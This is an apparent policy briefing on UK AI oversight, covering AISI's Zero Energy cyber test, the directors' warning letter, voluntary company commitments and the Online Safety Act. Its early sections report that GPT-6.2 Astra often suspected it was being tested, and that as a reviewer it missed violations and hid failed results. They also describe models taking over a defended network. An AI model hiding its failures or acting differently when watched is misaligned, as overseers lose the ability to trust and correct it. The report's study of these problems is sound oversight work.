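The network also limits what the Zero Energy result can show. It had automatic defences but no security team to watch for intruders and respond, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this could make an attack harder or easier, because a smaller network offers fewer ways in but is simpler to explore.

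AISI also misconfigured the test, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a defended network and take it over, but weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

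Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of runs. This matters much more for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, since a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whatever it suspected. In a test of behaviour, a model might follow the rules but break them elsewhere. It could also make an unsanctioned attack on a simulated target because it had worked out that the target was not real, and the result would then exaggerate the danger. AISI cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

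Faisal reports discouraging results from the same evaluation on using one AI model to check the conduct of another. GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It also hid failed results from reviewers. People cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents produce, so companies that rely on models as reviewers need them to do considerably better.

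Even a perfect test would describe only the version of the model that AISI received. The developer may change the model or its safeguards before release, or later add tools that let the model do more. Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time it was used. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute expects to test other companies' models on the range. Until it does, the result cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

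### The directors' letter of 29 November 2026

Two days before the Zero Energy results appeared, the institute's directors gave the Prime Minister a broader warning. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) concerns AI companies' growing use of AI to develop their next models. Downing Street published the four-page letter on 30 November, the day Burnham discussed it with the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

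The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI agents at these companies already write and run code, fix research systems and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Progress could accelerate as each better model speeds up work on the next. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement if it needs no human intervention. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

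They supported this with figures from the companies, which Faisal reports. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure shows how heavily it uses AI agents, which is a poor guide to how much they achieve. Anthropic's is closer to the directors' concern because it measures how much of the work AI leads.

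AISI had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. At the older rate, if models could complete a one-hour task, models a year later could complete one of nearly three hours. With a doubling time of five months, they could complete one of more than five hours.

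The directors told Burnham that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They feared that AI systems would take over more of AI development and speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems.

Their conclusion was more cautious than some of the headlines. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The growing use of AI in research is well documented, and the Zero Energy result fits the directors' account of rapid progress in cyber abilities. But continued acceleration is a forecast, and according to AISI's own guide, there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

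The letter also shows a limit of pre-release testing that better tests would not remove. AISI usually examines a model shortly before its public release, but the company may already have been using it for months to write code and run experiments. The danger the directors described would arise during those months. To watch for it, the government would need to know what companies do with models they have not yet released.

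### Whether the institute is still fit for purpose

Others were already asking whether AISI was enough before the letter appeared. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) wrote in October that AISI kept the UK in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful AI, but was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. AISI needs companies to trust it with unreleased models, and some of its critics want the government to confront those companies.

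In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After AISI evaluated Mythos in April, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

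Companies can also refuse that access. The *Financial Times* later reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* records that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI. The newspaper's report does not contradict what the minister told the Lords in June, since it concerned a later model, but it shows that past cooperation does not guarantee future access. The next section covers companies' promises of access and how well they have kept them.

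MPs have had trouble getting access to the institute. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet it in July 2026. On 7 September the committee wrote to de Zoete that its request had not been confirmed until that week, almost two months later, and pressed for a meeting to be arranged urgently (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The slow reply is a small failing, but it matters because AISI keeps part of its work confidential, so the public relies more than usual on Parliament to question it.

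The broader criticism is that the government chose to rely on a body without powers. One MP asked a minister whether voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient, given scientists' warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that existing regulations apply to AI when people use it, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring more chatbots under regulation. Neither measure would give AISI access to an unreleased model that a company did not want to share.

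The criticism of AISI's technical work is weaker. AISI built a test hard enough that a model released in July failed it, reported its own mistake in setting the test up, and gave the public a check on OpenAI's rating from outside OpenAI. Those are good reasons to fund the institute, but they do not settle what should happen when a company refuses a test or releases a model against its advice. Even with more money and better researchers, AISI could not compel companies to comply.

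AISI's role is nevertheless growing. The extra £120 million is meant to pay for technical standards as well as tests. Faisal reports that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20, a group of major economies, meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

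## What AI companies have promised the UK government

AISI's pre-release testing depends on promises that companies have made since 2023. They made the first at Bletchley Park and more at a summit in Seoul. Three companies later signed memoranda with the government, which has also issued a code of practice on the cyber security of AI. None of these documents is legally binding.

| Document | Who agreed to it | What it asks | Who checks | What follows a breach |
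|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park testing arrangement, November 2023 | A group of governments and leading developers | Cooperation on testing models before and after release | Nobody formally, though AISI knows when a company refuses it a model | Bad publicity, if the refusal becomes known |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, with others joining by February 2025 | Risk thresholds, a published framework, and no development or deployment of a model that cannot be kept below the thresholds | The company itself, though outsiders can read its framework | Bad publicity |
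| Memoranda of understanding, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each separately | Cooperation on public services, research and safety | The company and the government | Either side can stop cooperating |
| AI cyber security code of practice, January 2025 | No signatories; it addresses organisations that build or run AI | Protection of AI systems against attack | Nobody, unless a customer asks for proof | Nothing under the code itself |

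### Access for testing, from Bletchley Park

Before the November 2023 summit, the government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies so that outsiders could see how they were carrying out earlier voluntary promises, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. At the summit, several governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models. Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told MPs soon afterwards that the UK had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". She had just confirmed there would be no AI Bill in that session of Parliament, so the government was relying on goodwill for access to new models.

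The agreement was a chair's statement, which companies did not sign. It did not specify how long before release a developer should hand over a model, or how much of it the testers could see. A company could therefore refuse a request and still say it supported the arrangement. MPs nonetheless treated refusals as a breach in 2024.

The government has published little that shows how often companies cooperate. In October 2025 it told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models since its founding, according to Parallel Parliament. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament.

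Ministers have since given differing accounts of AISI's work with AI companies. According to Westminster Brief, one told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told MPs in July that AISI was receiving early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not list Meta or xAI, though this does not prove that either company refused. Narayan's narrower claim is safer to rely on, because "engaged with" can mean no more than a conversation.

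### How the Seoul commitments work

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further than the Bletchley arrangement because they cover what a company should do if it finds that its own model is dangerous. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China among the signatories. A British law could not easily have covered companies in so many countries. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

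*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists three intended outcomes: companies manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are open with outsiders about their methods.

A company first decides which severe harms its models might cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each harm, it sets a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It then publishes a framework explaining how it will test models against the thresholds and what safeguards it will add as a model approaches one. If the safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

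A company might decide that none of its models may give a science graduate substantial help in making a dangerous virus. If its tests show that a new model gives such help, the company may still release the model with filters that block those requests, provided it judges that the filters work. If testers keep getting past them, it should hold the model back. By December 2025, AISI's experts had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested, so the release decision depends heavily on how much effort a safeguard must withstand before the company calls it adequate. The company makes that judgement itself, after choosing the threshold and running the tests.

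In Seoul, governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples: a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight through deception or self-replication. The governments planned to discuss proposals at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit ended without agreed thresholds, and each company still sets its own.

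Bengio, who had led a scientific report for the Seoul summit, welcomed the commitments as a step forward. He added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

### The memoranda and the cyber security code

The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These agreements cover both safety and commerce. Anthropic's is officially about "AI opportunities", and the company announced it as a way to explore how AI could transform public services. OpenAI's covers possible investment in British data centres. Google DeepMind's covers scientific research as well as safety work with AISI.

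The memoranda commit three of the most important developers to working with the government, but give AISI no right to see any particular model. They also give the government mixed motives, because it wants investment and technology from companies whose products AISI examines.

People in government and at AI companies often know each other. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* concerns the job Sunak took with Anthropic after leaving office. The committee that vets former ministers' appointments found no suggestion that he had made decisions as Prime Minister in expectation of the role. Lord Booth-Smith, his former chief of staff in Downing Street, is now Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Such links may make cooperation easier, but they are also a reason to have someone outside the relationship check the companies' promises.

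In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the UK government proposed a voluntary AI cyber security code, which it would then take to a global standards body. The proposal mainly covered attacks on AI systems, and left aside wider safety questions and attacks that people carry out with AI. The code therefore has little bearing on a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra breaking into a company's network.

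The code is more useful to the furniture shop with a chat window. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal, and include assessing threats, securing suppliers and monitoring the system in use. A shop that followed them would have tested whether a customer could type an instruction that tricks the chatbot into revealing other people's orders. There is no penalty for ignoring the code, but the ICO could still act if personal data leaked. In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, which gives buyers specific requirements to write into a contract.

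### Whether companies have kept the Seoul commitments

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that twelve companies had published one. Sixteen had signed in Seoul alone, promising to publish by the Paris summit, so several had not kept the promise.

The researchers scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%.

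These scores measure documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The criteria are also stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company has broken 80% of its promises. However, one gap bears directly on the Seoul text. The researchers found that companies generally failed to specify the level of ability at which they would pause development, so nobody can tell whether those companies should have paused.

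A company can also change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would do so only under certain conditions, including a public acknowledgement. Still, the provision means OpenAI could lower its standards in response to a competitor's lower standards.

The best-known alleged breach concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it, a model card, about three weeks later. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing the model without safety information. Google had described the March version as experimental, and told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its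 commitments and that AISI had been among the model's outside testers.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument on openness, because people could already use the model, whatever Google called it. But the delay does not show that the model was unsafe or that Google had skipped its tests. No official body was responsible for deciding who was right, and Google faced no penalty.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

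A more serious test came on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners, with looser safeguards than its public models have. According to the *Financial Times*, the company had declined to give the model to AISI but had given it to similar American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models.

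On 9 September, Anthropic promised to give "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Under a voluntary system, a company can allow outside scrutiny and still choose who does it.

The refusal had a political cause. *Politico* reported on 24 September that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic said in its launch announcement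 that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan names only Mythos 5.1, so the two reports may describe the same refusal. In a statement quoted by AJ Bell, the Cabinet Office pointed out that OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release that month.

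Anthropic probably did not break the Seoul commitments, which mention evaluation by companies' home governments and by other bodies those governments consider appropriate. Anthropic's home government is the US government. The UK has a stronger argument under the Bletchley arrangement, because its purpose was to let governments examine models early. But the arrangement did not include a promise that any one government would see every model.

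The immediate danger to the British public was limited because only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But AISI lost an early view of what other models might soon be able to do, and the government had no legal means of getting it back.

The UK regained access to AI models by lobbying. On 12 October, after working with the US government, Narayan announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" about access to the latest models, but told Bloomberg that Britain could not assume the arrangement was permanent while it relied on other people's technology.

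### The companies before MPs

The next day, four companies appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Booth-Smith spoke for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta, according to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). De Zoete gave evidence after them, alongside senior officials.

In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needed independent testing. They also asked whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model and signs that human control was failing.

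Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first and explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that one former OpenAI researcher told MPs of an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance that AI was plotting against humanity. This second-hand account of one person's estimate is poor evidence of the actual risk, but it is better evidence that some people inside these companies have worries that their employers' published frameworks do not settle.

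The committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies at once and asked how they worked with AISI. Liam Byrne, its Labour chair, afterwards described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). He also said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. Byrne was opening an inquiry that would propose new rules, so his summary is hardly neutral. If he was right about the disagreement, however, companies were still interpreting their safety responsibilities differently more than two years after Seoul.

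Anthropic and the committee soon disagreed about access to a report by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. METR had examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had removed confidential material from the published version. Byrne asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to verify. White also praised Anthropic's work with AISI and said the company looked forward to continuing it.

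Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that information withheld from competitors could still be shown to MPs in private. This answers the objection about competitors, provided the committee can keep the report secure. Anthropic had done more than it had to by giving METR access, but it also decided what the public and Parliament could learn from the result.

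### For and against relying on promises

The best argument for voluntary cooperation is the quality of access it has produced. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute (AISI) works with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the safeguards of leading systems. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that government testers had found a general method of getting past its safeguards, and that it had redesigned them in response. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't as easily make engineers speak frankly about the model's weaknesses.

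Cooperation was also quick, since AISI did not have to wait for an AI Bill.

Trust is another reason, though it justifies less than companies sometimes claim. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as an independent technical body. But the paper also supports a narrow law on frontier AI that builds on the companies' existing commitments. Parliament could give enforcement to another body and leave testing to AISI.

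The UK also has limited leverage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside UK jurisdiction. Companies and their home governments have legitimate reasons to be careful about access, too. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the defence think tank RUSI, examines how adversaries might exploit the access developers give outside testers.

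The Mythos dispute weakens the argument from leverage, because the UK lost access without having passed any law that might have driven a company away. A UK statute might not have helped if Anthropic had been forced to choose between the UK and US governments, but it would at least have given the company a legal reason to resist the American request and ministers something besides goodwill to negotiate with.

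The main objection to voluntary promises is that companies set their own limits and judge whether they have kept to them, while competing to release models first. A careful company can lose ground to a less careful rival. The promises have worked best where testing also helped the developer by finding a flaw before criminals did. They have been less reliable when they conflicted with a release date or a request from the White House.

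In September 2026 the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). According to eWeek, Narayan had told MPs in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but the government had not announced any requirement to test models before release.

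## How the Online Safety Act works and is enforced

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Online Safety Act is binding law. Most of the services it covers have little to do with AI. They include social media, dating apps, online marketplaces, games and volunteer-run forums.

### An ordinary forum's duties

Suppose a retired teacher runs an allotment forum whose 6,000 members ask about potato blight, sell each other tools and send private messages. The forum is a user-to-user service because members can see what others post. The Act applies to it because most members live in the UK, even though the owner earns nothing from it.

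The owner first carries out an illegal content risk assessment. For each of more than a dozen kinds of offence, she rates how likely it is that someone will use the forum to commit it or to share illegal material, and how much harm would follow. She takes the forum's features into account, since private messages could let an adult groom a child and the tools-for-sale board could attract fraud. Existing services had to finish this assessment by 16 March 2025, and the duties to reduce the risks took effect the next day.

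Most of the assessment concerns priority offences, the crimes listed in the Act that services must take proactive measures against. Woodhouse's examples include terrorism, child sexual abuse, drugs and weapons offences, and extreme pornography. The owner must try to prevent members from encountering such material. For other illegal content, her main duty is to remove it quickly once she knows about it.

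Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* reports that Ofcom found a substantial number of the first round of risk assessments inconsistent or incomplete. Many providers had not named a senior person responsible for them. Providers also often gave little attention to risks from the design of their services, such as algorithms that make harmful posts more visible.

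The owner then carries out a children's access assessment to decide whether children are likely to use the forum. She can rule them out if she runs effective age checks. Otherwise, she must consider whether a significant number of under-18s use the forum, or whether it is the kind of site that would attract them. The Act sets no number for "significant". The owner of an allotment forum can probably conclude that it does not attract many children, but she must repeat the assessment at least once a year.

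If a provider decides that children are likely to use its service, it must also assess the risk to them from legal but harmful content. Under the strictest rules, services must prevent children from seeing pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect children from other harmful material, such as bullying and serious violence. These duties took effect on 25 July 2025.

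**Safety measures.** Ofcom's codes set out more measures for large or risky services. A small, low-risk forum needs someone accountable for safety, a way to remove illegal posts quickly, clear terms of service and a working complaints system. A provider that uses other measures instead must be able to explain how they meet its duties and how it took account of free expression and privacy.

A provider must keep a written record of its assessments and measures, which Ofcom can ask to see. Before making a significant change to its service, such as adding live video, it must assess the risks of that change.

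**Complaints.** Services must let users report illegal posts easily and challenge the removal of their own posts. Users who are still unhappy can complain to Ofcom, which does not settle individual cases but uses complaints as evidence of whether a service has adequate systems.

### Age checks

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Pornography services and the riskiest services where users share content must use methods that Ofcom considers "highly effective", such as matching a selfie to an identity document or estimating age from a face. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" does not count. According to Ofcom, services that publish their own pornography had to introduce such checks in January 2025, and those where users upload it had to do so in July 2025.

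MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026) reports over 69 million age checks across 32 services between July and December 2025. This was 23 times the number in the previous six months, which implies about 3 million checks in the period before the duties took effect.

Children have also noticed more age checks on social media. In Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 51% of 8- to 17-year-olds with profiles on popular services said that a service had asked them to prove their age, up from 41%. Among those asked, the share who had encountered facial age estimation rose from 5% to 28%. While 16% of children said they could get around an age check, 5% said they had done so. A quarter had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, but many people use VPNs for reasons other than avoiding age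 checks.

Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) concluded that age checks work when services implement them properly, but many services do not. Some platforms infer age from a user's behaviour, and Ofcom warned that this may miss significant numbers of children. Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services, so a child turned away from one can try another.

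The government wants to rely even more on age checks. In June 2026 it announced that it would require social media services to keep out under-16s, and the restrictions could start in 2027. The rule will have to change existing habits, because 90% of 8- to 12-year-olds told Ofcom that they used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more.

### From an information notice to a court order

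Ofcom usually begins by asking the provider for information. It can send an information notice, a legally binding demand for material such as the provider's risk assessment or details of its age checks. Ignoring the notice is an offence, even if the service turns out to be safe.

If Ofcom suspects a breach, it opens an investigation. If the evidence supports the suspicion, Ofcom issues a provisional decision that explains the alleged breach and any penalty it proposes. The provider can then respond. In its final decision, Ofcom can fine the provider, order it to fix the problem, and add a daily penalty until it complies.

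The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so it can be a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Qualifying revenue is, broadly, what the provider earns worldwide from the services that the Act regulates. A hypothetical dating app with £40 million of such revenue could be fined up to £18 million, or 45% of a year's revenue, because 10% of its revenue is only £4 million. A video platform with £6 billion could be fined up to £600 million. The percentage determines the maximum for any company with more than £180 million in qualifying revenue.

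These are maximums, and a fine must be proportionate to the breach. Ofcom (2026) announced on 4 September that it had fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for not answering an information notice. The site has since introduced age checks.

If a fine is not enough, Ofcom can ask a court to have a service blocked or cut off from companies it depends on, such as payment firms and advertisers.

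### Thirty-one fines and £135,000

Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October 2026, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's director for online safety to a House of Lords committee. He did not give a total for investigations, which Ofcom announces case by case.

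Griffiths explained that Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services posing specific risks to UK users, and that the vast majority of these were based overseas. If a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send in bailiffs. If it does not, Ofcom may need help from foreign police or private investigators even to find out who owns it, and a foreign court may not recognise the British judgment. Some providers have tried to avoid enforcement by registering in places that reveal little about company owners.

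A fine can change a provider's behaviour even if the provider does not pay it. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined £730,000 in September introduced age checks on its site, although it cannot have paid in full by the date of Griffiths' letter, when the fines paid totalled only £135,000. Other providers have withdrawn from the UK or ignored Ofcom. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that four of the sites with unpaid fines had blocked UK visitors and three were still running unchanged.

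Ofcom can ask a court to block a site only while the site is breaking its duties, not simply because the provider has not paid a fine. A provider can therefore avoid a court order without paying its fine by blocking British visitors or adding age checks, and it could reopen to British visitors later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek orders for non-payment alone, and in advance against sites that could easily return. He also wanted a lower threshold for urgent temporary orders, which now require nearly as much evidence as final ones.

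American law may be a harder obstacle. The message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court, and 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, argues that the judge's remarks show Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America. But he describes the remarks as *obiter dicta*, comments that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other courts. Congress is considering two bills that he says would let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders like Ofcom's. Ofcom could still ask a British court to block such a site in the UK without relying on an American court.

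Cases against large companies will be a better test of the fines, because these companies are more likely to have British assets and a reason to stay in the country. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub, does enough to keep children from seeing pornography. Ofcom's investigation of X over the Grok images also involves a company that could not easily disappear.

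### The code changes of 2026

Ofcom strengthened its codes during 2026. On 9 September, it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of a person (Ofcom, 2026).

A larger set of changes followed on 16 November, mostly about child sexual abuse material. One method, already common on large platforms, is hash matching. Software turns known illegal images into digital fingerprints, called hashes, and compares the hashes of new uploads against a database. The platform can then remove matching images without anyone looking at them. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), the new codes extend hash matching for abuse images to pornography sites and add hash matching for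 terrorist material.

Hash matching detects only images that someone has already found and added to the database, so it misses new photographs or deepfakes. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the new codes therefore also tell large platforms to look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. Software that does this has to judge what an image shows, so it is more likely to make mistakes than software that looks for copies.

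This search covers only content that users share publicly. Platforms cannot read encrypted chats, but Ofcom's guidance lets them judge a whole group by its picture, its description or coded terms that the police have reported. Campaigners wanted phones to scan images before sending them, but Ofcom said it had no power to regulate devices.

Platforms where users share content must also permanently ban adults who share abuse images or groom children. Victims are exempt, and people who promptly report an unwanted image may be too, because otherwise someone could get another user banned by sending them one. Platforms must keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of the feeds they recommend to children.

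The changes will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They are changes to codes of practice, although the department called them "new laws". The updated codes also reflect two offences added to the priority list: cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image) and encouraging or assisting serious self-harm.

### Whether children see less harmful content

On 22 October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory report on the subject, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reported that the new measures had not yet "significantly" changed how many children suffered harm from social media. Baroness Keeley, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, described the finding as no significant change nine months after the children's duties took effect.

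Ofcom had already found much the same at four months. It ran its Children's Online Safety Tracker survey in March and April 2025, before the duties began, and again that November and December. A research company recruited the children through parents who had signed up to online survey panels. The second survey had 3,387 respondents, of whom 1,652, all aged 11 to 17, answered the questions about harmful content. They read a list of types of harmful content, without being shown any, and said which they had come across in the past four weeks. Ofcom planned to repeat the survey every autumn and spring, so the next would fall in spring 2026, about nine months after the duties began.

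| What 11- to 17-year-olds recalled from the past four weeks | Before the duties | Four months after |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful kinds, which services must prevent children from seeing | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Content they thought inappropriate and that upset, scared or discomforted them | 29% | 24% |

The rise from 70% to 73% could be due to chance. Ofcom's technical report on the survey, *Children’s Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, states that for percentages around this level, a difference must exceed 3.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. The true change could therefore plausibly range from a fall of half a point to a rise of 6.5 points. The survey was large enough to detect a substantial fall in exposure but did not find one.

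The survey might still have missed a real improvement, because a child who used to see fifty harmful posts a month and now sees two counts the same both times. Children may also have become better at recognising harmful content, or more willing to report it when surveyed. The fall in upsetting content from 29% to 24% is statistically significant, and Ofcom thought it might mean that children were seeing less of the worst material. But the share who recalled the kinds of content that the Act treats as most harmful did not fall.

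Results varied more between individual platforms. Children named TikTok more often as a source of the most harmful kinds of content (42%, up from 35%), and YouTube and Facebook less often. Personal feeds, the posts that a platform's algorithm chooses for each user, were the most common route to harmful content. Ofcom had asked the major platforms to explain by the end of April 2026 how they would make children's feeds safe. TikTok and YouTube did not commit to significant changes and said their feeds were already safe, according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*.

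There is no comparison group of similar British children whom the Act does not protect, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister behind the original white paper, told the Lords committee that online harms keep multiplying, so a lack of improvement might mean the law was keeping pace. He admitted to feeling something like a parent's responsibility for the Act. The survey cannot test his explanation, but it does count against any claim that the Act has already made a large difference.

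### Criticism from both sides

Supporters of the Act mostly blame Ofcom. Wright told the Lords committee that "the Act allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, said Ofcom had concentrated on removing illegal content and checking ages, both of which the Act mentions explicitly. She had expected it to do more about how companies design their services. This fits the survey's finding on personal feeds, since removing illegal posts does not stop an algorithm from recommending legal but harmful ones to a child.

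Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft law, said Ofcom had told the Lords that platforms had no general obligation to search for illegal content, although the Act requires them to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content. Collins is a good source on what his committee intended, but a court would start with the text that Parliament passed. Under the Act, Ofcom's codes also cannot recommend that platforms use software to scan private messages.

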